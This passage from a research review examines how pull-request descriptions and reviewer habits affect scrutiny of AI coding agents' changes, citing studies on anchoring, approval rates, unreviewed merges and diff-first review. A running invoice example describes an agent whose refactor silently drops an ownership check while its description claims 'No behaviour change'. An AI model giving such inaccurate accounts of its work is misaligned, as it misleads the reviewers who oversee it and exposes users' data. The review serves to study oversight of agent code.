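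Two experiments on anchoring give more convincing evidence of an effect on opinions. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) showed 43 students three Java methods, each with a fake "understandability" score. Roughly half the students saw a 4 and the others saw an 8, on a scale where 10 means very hard to understand. Students who saw a 4 rated the methods' difficulty 5.1 on average, and those who saw an 8 rated it 6.9. The difference was large, at about 1.3 standard deviations.

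This experiment also tested whether the students understood the code. For each method they worked out what it would return for five inputs, and what its documentation implied that it should return. The researchers had warned them that the two might differ. Comparing the text with the code in this way is close to what a reviewer does when she checks a description. The fake score made no detectable difference, and both groups averaged 0.37 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy:

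*score* = (correct answers / 30) × (1 − time / longest time taken by anyone)

Combining accuracy and speed into one score could hide the effect that matters here. If an "easy" rating makes people faster and more careless, the score could stay the same. Suppose a student gets 24 of 30 answers right in half of the longest time. The score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Another student, reassured by a low difficulty rating, hurries and gets only 20 right in 40% of the longest time. That score is 0.67 × (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.4.

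The students also had to answer every question, whereas a reviewer can decide that a method looks fine and move on. The result is some evidence that a misleading hint doesn't stop people from understanding code when they work through it. It doesn't show whether the hint makes them less likely to work through the code, which is probably the more important question for pull requests.

In the follow-up, *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022), the hint came before the code, as a description usually does. The participants were 206 students and 50 professionals. Some read that an expert system had rated the code 3 out of 10 for difficulty, others read that the rating was 8, and the rest got no rating. Each then rated one of two Java functions on the same scale. The table gives average ratings, calculated here by combining the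 published figures for students and professionals.

| | Hint: 3 out of 10 | No hint | Hint: 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier function | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Harder function | 4.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

The hint had a statistically significant effect overall (standardised coefficient 0.165), but the choice of function mattered considerably more (0.418). On the harder function, ratings followed the hint, as anchoring predicts. On the easier one, people with no hint gave the highest ratings, which anchoring doesn't predict. This may be chance, as the paper found no significant difference in the hint's effect between the two functions. It also found no significant difference between students and professionals, but some of its groups of professionals were tiny, with as few as two people.

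This experiment shows that a sentence read beforehand can modestly change a professional's opinion of code. It could not test whether reviewers miss faults, because the instructions described the code as bug-free. To conclude that reviewers approve bad code because of the description, we would also need evidence that their opinion of the code affects how much effort they put into the review, and that less effort leads them to miss faults. Yabesi and colleagues have some evidence on effort. Tufano and colleagues have some on missed faults, but they studied a different kind of text.

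### Why merge rates don't settle it

Researchers can look for the effect of descriptions in repositories, which record millions of real decisions. Pirouzkhah and colleagues analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects. They collected the elements that guides recommend for a description, such as the purpose of the pull request, an explanation of the code, and the kind of feedback the author wants, then used a language model to label which elements each description contained. The data come from a 2019 archive, so almost all the descriptions were written by people for other people.

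Most elements had little or no association with a pull request's outcome. The main exceptions were explaining the code and asking for a particular kind of feedback. In a model whose only other input was the project, the six elements that the researchers could analyse explained about 0.6% of the variation in merge decisions. The paper describes pull requests that ask for a particular kind of feedback as 64–72% more likely to be merged, but these figures come from odds ratios, which overstate the change in likelihood when most pull requests are merged. If a project merges 80% of pull requests without a feedback request, an odds ratio of 1.72 corresponds to merging 87% of those with one. From the same 80% baseline, the odds ratio of 1.21 for explaining the code corresponds to 83%.

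The feedback request probably doesn't persuade reviewers by making them less careful. Pull requests with one had more review comments and took longer to close, which suggests that reviewers were more involved. Authors who ask for specific feedback may also be more likely to respond to it and fix what reviewers find. The analysis controls for several characteristics of the author and the change, but not for whether the author tends to act on feedback.

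These associations can be misleading. For example, earlier research summarised by Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that description length was the most important of several predictors of how long a pull request stays open, and that longer descriptions went with slower reviews. Cutting the text in half would not make reviews much faster, because big, difficult changes need more explaining and more reviewing.

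In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied the descriptions AI agents wrote for 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev dataset. Of the five agents, only OpenAI Codex often used headings and lists. GitHub Copilot wrote long descriptions with many code blocks, Claude Code wrote long ones with emojis, and Cursor wrote polite plain prose. Merge rates ranged from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for Codex, and the paper associates more structured descriptions with faster responses and completion.

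Each agent has its own description style, so comparing styles also means comparing five products that differ in code quality, change size and users. Codex, for example, made smaller changes than the others. The comparison therefore can't establish that headings get code merged, and Watanabe and colleagues say that their data don't support causal claims.

Half of the completed Codex pull requests were merged or closed within 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute, which is barely enough time to read a description, let alone compare it with a diff. I suspect that the person who gave Codex the task had often already seen the result and merged it straight away, so the description had no reviewer to influence. Across all five agents, only 7,408 of the pull requests, or 22%, received any comment from a reviewer.

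Politeness doesn't seem to have persuaded reviewers to accept changes. Cursor's pull requests drew the highest proportion of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate. Watanabe and colleagues note that negative comments are often about presentation, so reviewers can dislike how an agent presents a change and still accept the code.

Good descriptions should get more code merged, so an increase in merging, even in a perfectly controlled experiment, wouldn't show that descriptions mislead people. Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests, 900 sound and 100 faulty. These made-up figures show what could happen with no descriptions, with informative ones, and with merely persuasive ones.

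| Descriptions | Sound changes merged | Faulty changes merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 40 | 76% |
| Informative | 790 | 30 | 82% |
| Persuasive | 750 | 70 | 82% |

The merge rate rises by the same amount with informative and persuasive descriptions, but reviewers accept fewer faulty changes than before with informative ones and many more with persuasive ones. Telling these effects apart requires knowing which changes were faulty. A repository doesn't reliably record that, because a fault the reviewer missed may still be undetected. The low merge rate of mismatched pull requests is hard to interpret for the same reason.

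### What the diff can't tell her

Descriptions can help reviewers because a diff shows what changed but often not why. Pirouzkhah and colleagues surveyed developers and received 57 valid responses. Of the respondents, 60% called descriptions very or extremely important for the pull requests they had reviewed, and 3% called them not at all important. Respondents said that descriptions help them understand a change, navigate complicated code and review more efficiently, and that they leave a record for future developers. They most consistently valued the purpose of the change, the reason for it and links to related issues.

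People who care about descriptions were probably more likely to answer the survey, and it measures what developers value, which may not be what makes their reviews accurate. The repository data are consistent with the answers, though. Pull-request authors were more likely to write a description when the code was complex or the project was older. Contributors with many earlier pull requests were less likely to write one, perhaps because their reviewers already knew the context.

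*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites research which found that about 44% of commit messages omitted either what had changed or why. Changes whose messages gave no reason tended to have more defects and were less likely to be accepted. Careful programmers may write both better messages and better code, so improving the messages wouldn't necessarily prevent defects. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for agents, which can produce a fluent reason for any change.

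Reviewers can also get context from outside the description. Five of the ten reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed stressed the value of agreeing on an approach with the author beforehand, which leaves less for the description to explain. This works within a team but is harder when the author is a stranger, or when someone gave an agent the task an hour earlier and the reviewer had not heard about it.

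Whether a change is correct sometimes depends on context that the diff doesn't show. Suppose the team in the invoice example had recently moved its ownership checks into a shared layer that runs before `get_invoice`. Deleting `require_owner` would then be sensible, but the diff would look the same. A reviewer who saw only the diff might reject a good change, or spend half an hour finding where the check had gone. If the agent had written "Ownership is now checked in the request layer, so this call is redundant", she would know where to look and could check the claim in a few minutes.

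## Whether reviewers over-trust AI-generated changes

Reviewers mostly say they trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones. But on GitHub, people who regularly review agents' pull requests tend to approve them more readily as they gain experience. Neither finding shows whether reviewers trust agents too much, because that depends on how good the code is. In an experiment with 385 participants, where the researchers knew which changes were wrong, people accepted more of the wrong ones when the code was complex. Labeling changes as AI-generated made no detectable difference.

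### What reviewers say

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) analyses what appears to be the survey of 239 practitioners described earlier. Each person answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mainly by AI. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
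| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Usually approves once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approves after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval over a remaining doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Based on their two trust ratings, 64.9% of people trusted AI-written changes less, 24.3% trusted both kinds equally and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. The question about doubt concerned a part of the change that was probably fine but that the reviewer had no time to check.

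Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they take. Working out the intent from the description ranked first for human-written changes, with an average rank of 2.98, but averaged 4.01 for AI-written ones. Running the code moved up from 5.98 to 4.91. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." If reviewers work the way they say they do, an agent's description should influence them less than a colleague's would.

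There are reasons to doubt that reviewers behave as their questionnaire answers suggest. Asking about human and AI authors side by side invites people to give different answers, and few professionals like to admit that they approve code without reviewing it carefully. Blocking a change is also easier in a questionnaire, where no colleague is waiting for the merge. Rahman and colleagues present the answers as stated judgements, not behaviour. Even if the answers are accurate, they don't show whether the lower trust is justified, and some of these reviewers may be too suspicious.

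The survey gives only slight evidence that reviewers become less suspicious with experience. People who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller trust gap, but the correlation was weak (−0.13), and two other analyses of the same question found no significant relationship.

### Approvals rise with experience

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in reviewers' behaviour. They followed 400 people from the AIDev dataset, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, through 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They compared each person's later reviews with their earlier ones, which controls for stable differences in strictness between reviewers.

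The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When all the reviews were sorted into ten groups by experience, the share rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The smaller figure is safer to rely on because every reviewer contributes to both halves. The paper doesn't make clear whether the last of the ten groups contains the final tenth of each person's reviews or the reviews with the highest running numbers. In the second case, most of that group would come from the busiest reviewers, who may have been more lenient all along. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

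These percentages are also shares of reviews, not of pull requests. A GitHub reviewer can submit several reviews of one pull request, and each can be an approval, a request for changes or just a comment. In the least experienced group, about 61% of reviews were just comments. A reviewer who comments twice before approving one pull request, and only once before approving a later one, raises her approval rate from one in three to one in two, although she accepted both changes. Part of the increase may therefore reflect shorter discussions rather than more acceptance.

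The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also grew, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests were waiting longer in a queue and getting less active attention once a reviewer reached them, though they measured only the wait.

### Habit or better code

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents deserve more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or repeated good experiences may have made them approve by reflex (habituation). They favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556).

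That correlation is weak evidence for habituation. If later pull requests had fewer problems, reviewers would comment less and approve more, even if they read every line as carefully as before.

The approval rate alone reveals little about whether reviewers over-trust AI-generated changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of agents' changes are sound, and a reviewer's first response is to approve 45% of the sound ones and 5% of the faulty ones. Her approval rate is 29%. If agents improve until 75% of their changes are sound, and she reviews exactly as before, it rises to 35%. It also rises to 35% if agents don't improve but she starts approving 20% of the faulty changes. About 4% of her approvals are faulty after the agents improve, compared with 23% after her reviewing changes.

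Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. All four agents they compare received updates during 2025. They offer some evidence against this explanation. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, though a change can become more correct without shrinking. When they modelled each reviewer's approvals using both the reviewer's experience and the date, experience mattered and the date hardly did. This counts somewhat against updates explaining the whole rise, but a reviewer's experience and the date increase together, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, their effects are hard to tell apart.

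Experience could also improve the code itself. Reviewers often assign the agent's tasks themselves, and with practice they learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them. Their later pull requests would then be better than their early ones, even if the agent and their standards stayed the same. In the model, both this improvement and habituation would appear as an effect of experience.

The most informative check is a comparison with human authors, based on 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests that Yu and colleagues collected from the same repositories. In January 2025, approvals made up 30.7% of reviews for agents and 37.8% for people. By June, the share for people had fallen to 29.1%, and the share for agents was about 10 points higher. The fall in approvals of human work suggests that reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

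Something specific to agents therefore changed, but it may not have been trust. If teams gradually gave agents their routine work and left people the harder changes, the approval rates would have moved apart even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. The comparison is also between two pools of reviews, not the same reviewers over time, because only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods. By July the human pool had shrunk to 207 reviews.

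The increase is statistically clear only for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor include zero. In Gong and colleagues' data, Copilot's descriptions also failed to match the code more often than any other agent's, apparently because many of its pull requests were unfinished. Copilot therefore had the most room for improvement.

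### What an AI label changes

An experiment can rule out better code as an explanation by showing reviewers the same code and varying only who they are told wrote it. Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is a small edit suggested in response to a reviewer's comment. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI, and they knew whether each revision was correct.

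This let them separate two errors that an approval rate combines, which they call over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) and under-compliance (rejecting a correct one). Complex code significantly increased over-compliance. The label had no statistically supported effect, either on its own or on the effect of complexity.

This null result doesn't prove that labels never matter, and a one-click revision is a much smaller decision than a whole pull request. But people accepted wrong code more often when it was hard to follow, whoever they thought had written it, which suggests that bad approvals can have causes other than automation bias. If agents submit large or convoluted changes, reviewers could approve more faulty code without trusting AI more than they trust people. In the practitioner survey, about a quarter of the 158 respondents who explained why approving AI-written changes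 was harder mentioned large scope or volume.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before tools like ChatGPT existed. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled for some participants but not others.

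Participants looked longer at passages with the label. On a 25-line passage the difference was about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, while on very short passages it was negligible. Khojah and colleagues use the distance participants' eyes jumped between fixations as a measure of thoroughness, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading. The label didn't change this distance, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

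Participants may have spent some of the extra time on the label's contents. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Some treated the prompt as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. A careful reviewer would use a pull-request description in roughly the same way, so the effect may come partly from having something to check the code against rather than from suspicion of AI.

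The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues deliberately didn't count how many each participant found. Looking longer may well have helped participants find faults, since earlier research they cite found that time spent looking at faulty code correlated with the number of faults found. The extra time could also mean that participants found the labelled code distracting.

Older experiments don't suggest that labels make people lenient either. Rahman and colleagues summarise one by Huang et al., in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. The label referred to an automated repair tool that predates large language models. Khojah and colleagues report that in another experiment, by Bertram et al., reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a patch was automated. That shift would be bad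 in a pull request where an agent also wrote the tests.

However, all of these experiments were short. Reviewing changes with an unfamiliar label for an hour can't reproduce the effect of approving fifty good changes from the same agent, so the experiments are poor evidence against habituation.

### Whether anyone reviews

Many agent pull requests have no record that anyone other than the author looked at the code. Discussions of over-trust tend to assume that a reviewer read the code and judged it too favorably.

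Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in the curated part of AIDev. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. AI tools alone reviewed another 22.7%, and the remaining 15.9% had some visible human participation.

When Duma and colleagues compared only repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, they found that people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. They didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, but the similar rates make it hard to blame the lack of review on special trust in agents. Much open-source code is merged without a recorded human review, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

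In the shared repositories, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. A long discussion under an agent's pull request may therefore include many instructions but little evaluation of the code.

Someone may have read the code even if no review was recorded. Duma and colleagues count a pull request with no comments as unreviewed, although a reviewer may have approved it without commenting. The record is particularly poor for some agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work under the developer's own account, so their pull requests carry her name. When she merges one, the history shows only an author merging her own work, whether or not she read the diff. In the same collection, 24.2% of agent pull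 requests had at least one formal review.

Similarly, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of the 6,819 agent pull requests that projects accepted, or 22%.

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, studied who does the work in 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that a single developer both reviewed the change and added commits to it in 78.9% of these pull requests. The article describes a developer who reads the agent's code, fixes any problems and merges it.

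That description may be too generous. It is hard to reconcile with the 61.4% of agent pull requests that have no recorded review, unless Raida and Hou count a lot of activity that Duma and colleagues don't. Raida and Hou do also use records of who merged or closed each pull request. Because some agents work through a developer's account, some of the commits Raida and Hou attribute to people may be the agent's own. The figure does show that usually only one person was involved.

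The person reviewing an agent's pull request often set the task as well. They know what they wanted, so they can spot when the agent has done something else. But if they misunderstood something when writing the instructions, they will probably still misunderstand it during the review. A second reader would be more likely to catch the mistake, though Raida told Help Net Security that a second person made almost no difference to acceptance. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. The first group included more new features and the second more fixes, and nobody tracked whether the merged code later had problems.

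### A company that doubled its output

The open-source data mostly come from the first half of 2025, when agent pull requests were still new to many projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company until April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of its pull requests. In June 2025 the company's technology chief had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

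Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Because the company also had more active developers, total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
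| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The volume of pull requests tripled, so the number with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds even though their share fell. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but roughly doubled their approvals without comments. This looks more like reviewers having a fixed capacity for careful review and a growing workload than like them losing interest.

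Reviewers didn't go easier on AI-written changes in particular. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, pull requests with the company's AI label were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The company chose which pull requests to label, so labeled ones may differ from the rest in other ways. If anything, these figures fit the wariness that people express in surveys.

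Research on automation suggests that reviewers may over-trust AI-generated changes as their workload grows. He et al. cite work, including Parasuraman and Riley's, which warns that people tend to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they are supervising. Rahman et al. describe an experiment by Perry et al. in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing a colleague's, so the finding doesn't apply directly to code review.

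At this company, the available measures of quality didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and most maintenance problems. The missing permission check in the invoice example would be one of those defects, because people undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and users who can see too much rarely complain.

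So the data fit two possibilities. This company may have cut its human review without losing much, either because the code was good enough or because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. Or it may have accumulated faults that will surface later.

### Redundant code and polite comments

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer more direct evidence of misplaced trust. It reports that agents write more redundant code than people do, but that reviewers respond to agents' pull requests with less negative emotion. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code lowers reviewers' vigilance.

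The paper measures redundancy by comparing each function that a pull request adds with the functions already in the project and scoring the pull request by its closest match. A high score suggests that the new code reimplements something that already existed. Across 617 pull requests in a single repository, agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's averaged 0.15. A pull request that adds no functions presumably scores zero, so the gap may partly reflect how often agents and people add functions.

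A language model classified the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's work, and less often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Even if the classifications are accurate, calling the comments on agents' work "less negative" is only partly right, because they showed sadness more often.

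Huang and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers were milder about the redundant pull requests than about the others, so their study can't show how reviewers reacted to redundancy. The difference in tone could also have more ordinary explanations. Duma and colleagues found that many human comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to the agent, and an instruction like "fix the failing test" reads as neutral. People may also see little point in getting angry at software, and a calm comment can still reject the change.

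The paper does identify a plausible blind spot. A reviewer who looks only at a diff can't see that the project already has a function for the same job, and tests won't reveal it either. This applies to human authors as well, but it would matter more for agents if they do duplicate code more often. In the survey, 27% of the practitioners who found AI-written changes harder to approve mentioned unnecessary complexity, duplication or difficult maintenance.

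### How much trust is too much

To call an approval over-trusting, one has to know how likely the change was to be faulty and what a fault would have cost. Suppose a careful review costs *c* hours and catches a share *d* of faults, a fault that gets through costs *L* hours to deal with later, and *p* is the chance that a change contains one. Careful review is worth the time if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

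If a review takes 20 minutes and catches half of all faults, and a typical missed fault wastes ten hours, then careful review saves time when more than about one change in 15 is faulty. A reviewer who skims the work of an agent that makes a faulty change once in 50 isn't over-trusting it. In access control, where a missed fault might waste a thousand hours, the threshold is about one in 1,500, so skimming that agent's changes would be reckless.

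Falling review effort and rising approval rates are therefore signs of over-trust only if they exceed what the improvement in the code justifies. Of the review studies in this section, only the experiment by Singh and colleagues measured how often people accepted changes that the researchers knew to be wrong, and it found no sign that AI authorship raised that rate. The clearest case of people trusting AI-written code too much is probably Wen and colleagues' earlier experiment, in which students accepted more of a model's wrong programs after the model's training. But those students were judging answers to programming problems, not changes to a system they knew. The study by He and colleagues has the best evidence from real work, but reverts and follow-up fixes reveal only the faults that somebody noticed.

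Existing data could provide the missing measurement. The pull requests in AIDev are public, so experts could sample some that the same reviewers approved early and late, and look for faults without knowing when each was approved. More faults in the later approvals would be good evidence of declining scrutiny, while fewer may mean the reviewers had learned what the agent was good at.

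## Reading the code before the description

In diff-first review, a reviewer reads the diff and writes down a judgement before she opens the author's description. This is meant to keep a reassuring description from shaping her first impression of the code. In one experiment, which involved choosing ingredients for meals rather than reviewing code, people followed bad AI advice less often if they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it. The evidence from code review is less direct and comes mostly from studies of the order in which reviewers see files.

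### How it works

The reviewer does five things in order:

1. Read the task or issue.
2. Read the diff.
3. Write down what the change does and any doubts about it.
4. Open the description.
5. Compare the description with the notes.

The reviewer's notes can be two or three lines long, but she has to write them before she opens the description. Otherwise she may read the agent's account and believe she had thought the same all along.

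The reviewer should check the description for claims that the diff doesn't support, and her notes for changes that the description leaves out. The second check should help with descriptions that are true but selective, because the author didn't choose which changes went into her notes.

A team could instead remove the description. This would keep it from misleading reviewers, but they also wouldn't learn, for example, that the ownership check has moved to another layer.

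A compromise is to show the purpose of the change from the start and hide any claims that it is correct. In the invoice example, the reviewer would see "Tidy up the invoice lookup" but not "No behaviour change" or "All 42 tests pass". This keeps the part of a description that developers value most. But calling a change a "refactor" both gives its purpose and claims that the code still behaves the same way, so hiding the claim means hiding part of the purpose. Somebody also has to separate the purpose from the claims, and if the agent does it, a claim of correctness can end up in the visible part. Taking the purpose from the issue avoids this problem, if there is an issue and it is still accurate.

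### The invoice change, diff first

Suppose the issue asks someone to tidy up the billing code. The reviewer learns from it that the code should behave as it did before, which she can test. But she also learns to expect a cleanup, so the issue partly frames the change for her before she reads the agent's description.

She then reads the diff, which removes four lines and adds one. She could notice the missing check here, but she is more likely to notice it when she writes her notes. If she accounts for every removed line, she has to write something about `require_owner`. She might write "drops the ownership check" and so find the fault. Or she might write "the helper now does the lookup, the error and the ownership check". That is wrong, but it is a specific claim that she can check by opening `find_or_404`.

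A vaguer note, such as "moves the invoice lookup into a shared helper", doesn't help her find the line that she and the agent have both overlooked. It may even do harm, because when she then reads "Pure refactor" in the description, she may take its match with her note as independent confirmation.

She could also notice the problem and then dismiss it. Suppose she writes "Is ownership still checked?" and then reads "No behaviour change. All 42 tests pass." in the description, which seems to answer her question. A sensible rule would be to let only code or a test settle a doubt she has written down. She would then look for a test that requests another user's invoice, and wouldn't find one.

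Diff-first review protects the reviewer from being anchored by the agent's account, but she may become anchored to her own first reading instead. If the team really had moved its ownership checks elsewhere, "drops the ownership check" would still be a reasonable first note. Having written it down, she might defend it even when the description gives a good explanation.

### Deciding before the advice arrives

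Psychologists call designs like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

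Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, and others had no AI. In the three forcing designs, participants either made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove, with the forcing designs combined.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
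|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think before they saw or accepted its advice raised the share of correct picks from 8% to 27%. People with no AI still did much better, at 49%, so the wrong advice continued to do a lot of harm. On this evidence, removing a misleading description would protect a reviewer better than delaying it. Over all the questions, though, people with no AI did worst, because they also went without the good advice.

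Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. The published averages imply that people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw correct advice at once and about 67% of the time with forcing, though these figures are rough because the averages are rounded and adjusted. Forcing gained 19 points on wrong advice and lost about 5 on right advice, so it would leave overall accuracy unchanged if the advice were wrong about one time in five.

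This matters for code review because most descriptions are probably not badly misleading. If 5% were, and the figures from the meal experiment applied, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. It could still be worthwhile, because approving a bad change can expose customers' invoices, while questioning a good one usually takes only a short conversation. But a team that tries diff-first review should expect some extra questions about good changes.

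The experiment also can't show that deciding first caused the improvement, because the three designs didn't differ significantly from one another. A short delay may work about as well. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they made an initial decision before seeing a recommendation.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64 for advice shown at once. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though these differences weren't statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A team that chose its review process based on reviewers' preferences might therefore choose a less effective one.

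Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition). When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which may be due to chance. But on the easier measure of choosing the right ingredient to remove, both groups gained about the same amount, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% for everyone else. People who enjoy effortful thinking also liked forcing significantly less.

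Professional reviewers may react differently from people earning $2.50 for a 15-minute task. The AI's advice also answered the question participants were given, whereas a pull-request description gives background and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. The description may therefore have less influence than the advice did, and delaying it may help less.

### Whether order changes what reviewers find

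*First Come First Served* gives the clearest evidence that presentation order can affect whether people find faults in code. Its 106 participants saw the files in one of two orders, and whichever of the two planted faults came first in one order came last in the other.

One fault was in a discount function. According to the comment above the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 got a discount, but the code left out level 2. The fault was found by 34 of 56 people (61%) when this file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last, so the chance of finding it was about 41% lower when the file came last. The paper describes this as 64% lower odds, which some later papers misquote as a 64% lower chance.

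The other fault was a missing `break`, a keyword that stops a program from running on into the next case. Of the 50 people who saw its file first, 26 found the fault, compared with 24 of the 56 who saw it last. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the true effect could plausibly range from 10 percentage points in favour of last place to 28 in favour of first, so order may still affect whether people find this kind of fault.

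The researchers suggest that a missing `break` is a familiar pattern that people recognise on sight, while to find the discount fault they have to compare the documentation with the code. The deleted ownership check is probably more like the discount fault, because a reviewer has to work out what the old code did and notice that the new code doesn't do it.

Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so the cause was probably fading attention rather than persuasion. This therefore isn't a test of diff-first review, but it does suggest a side effect. If people are least careful with whatever they read last, reviewers who start with the diff will give the code their best attention and compare it with the description when they are tired.

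After seeing where the faults were, 73% of participants said position had not affected whether they found the fault in the discount function. So reviewers who are sure a description doesn't influence them may also be mistaken.

Other experiments suggest that order redirects attention. In one by Spadini and colleagues, summarised by Bouraffa and Zaidman, 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews. Those who read the tests first found a larger share of the faults in the tests and the same share of the faults in the main code. In another, by Olewicki and colleagues, 29 expert reviewers wrote 23% more comments when a tool put the files most likely to need attention at the top. More comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers found more faults, but they also got somewhat better at identifying the files that needed attention.

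In real projects, any effect of file order on missed faults seems to be small. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed fault if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to it. The share rose from 56.7% for first files to 61.5% for thirtieth files. Only a large pull request has a thirtieth file, so size may explain some of the increase. The measure is also loose, since it counts more than half of all files as having a missed fault.

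Reviewers don't always follow the displayed order. Bouraffa and Zaidman found that in 44.6% of pull requests, reviewers commented on files out of alphabetical order. These reviewers commented on a slightly larger share of the files (42.1% versus 39.0%) and were less likely to approve in the first round, but they may have been more careful or had more to object to.

The same researchers describe interviews at Microsoft in which some developers read the description carefully, while others went straight to a particular file. The second group said this was easier when they owned the files or knew them well. So some reviewers already do something close to diff-first review, at least with familiar code. The main change for them would be writing down a judgement before reading the description.

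### Hiding the author instead

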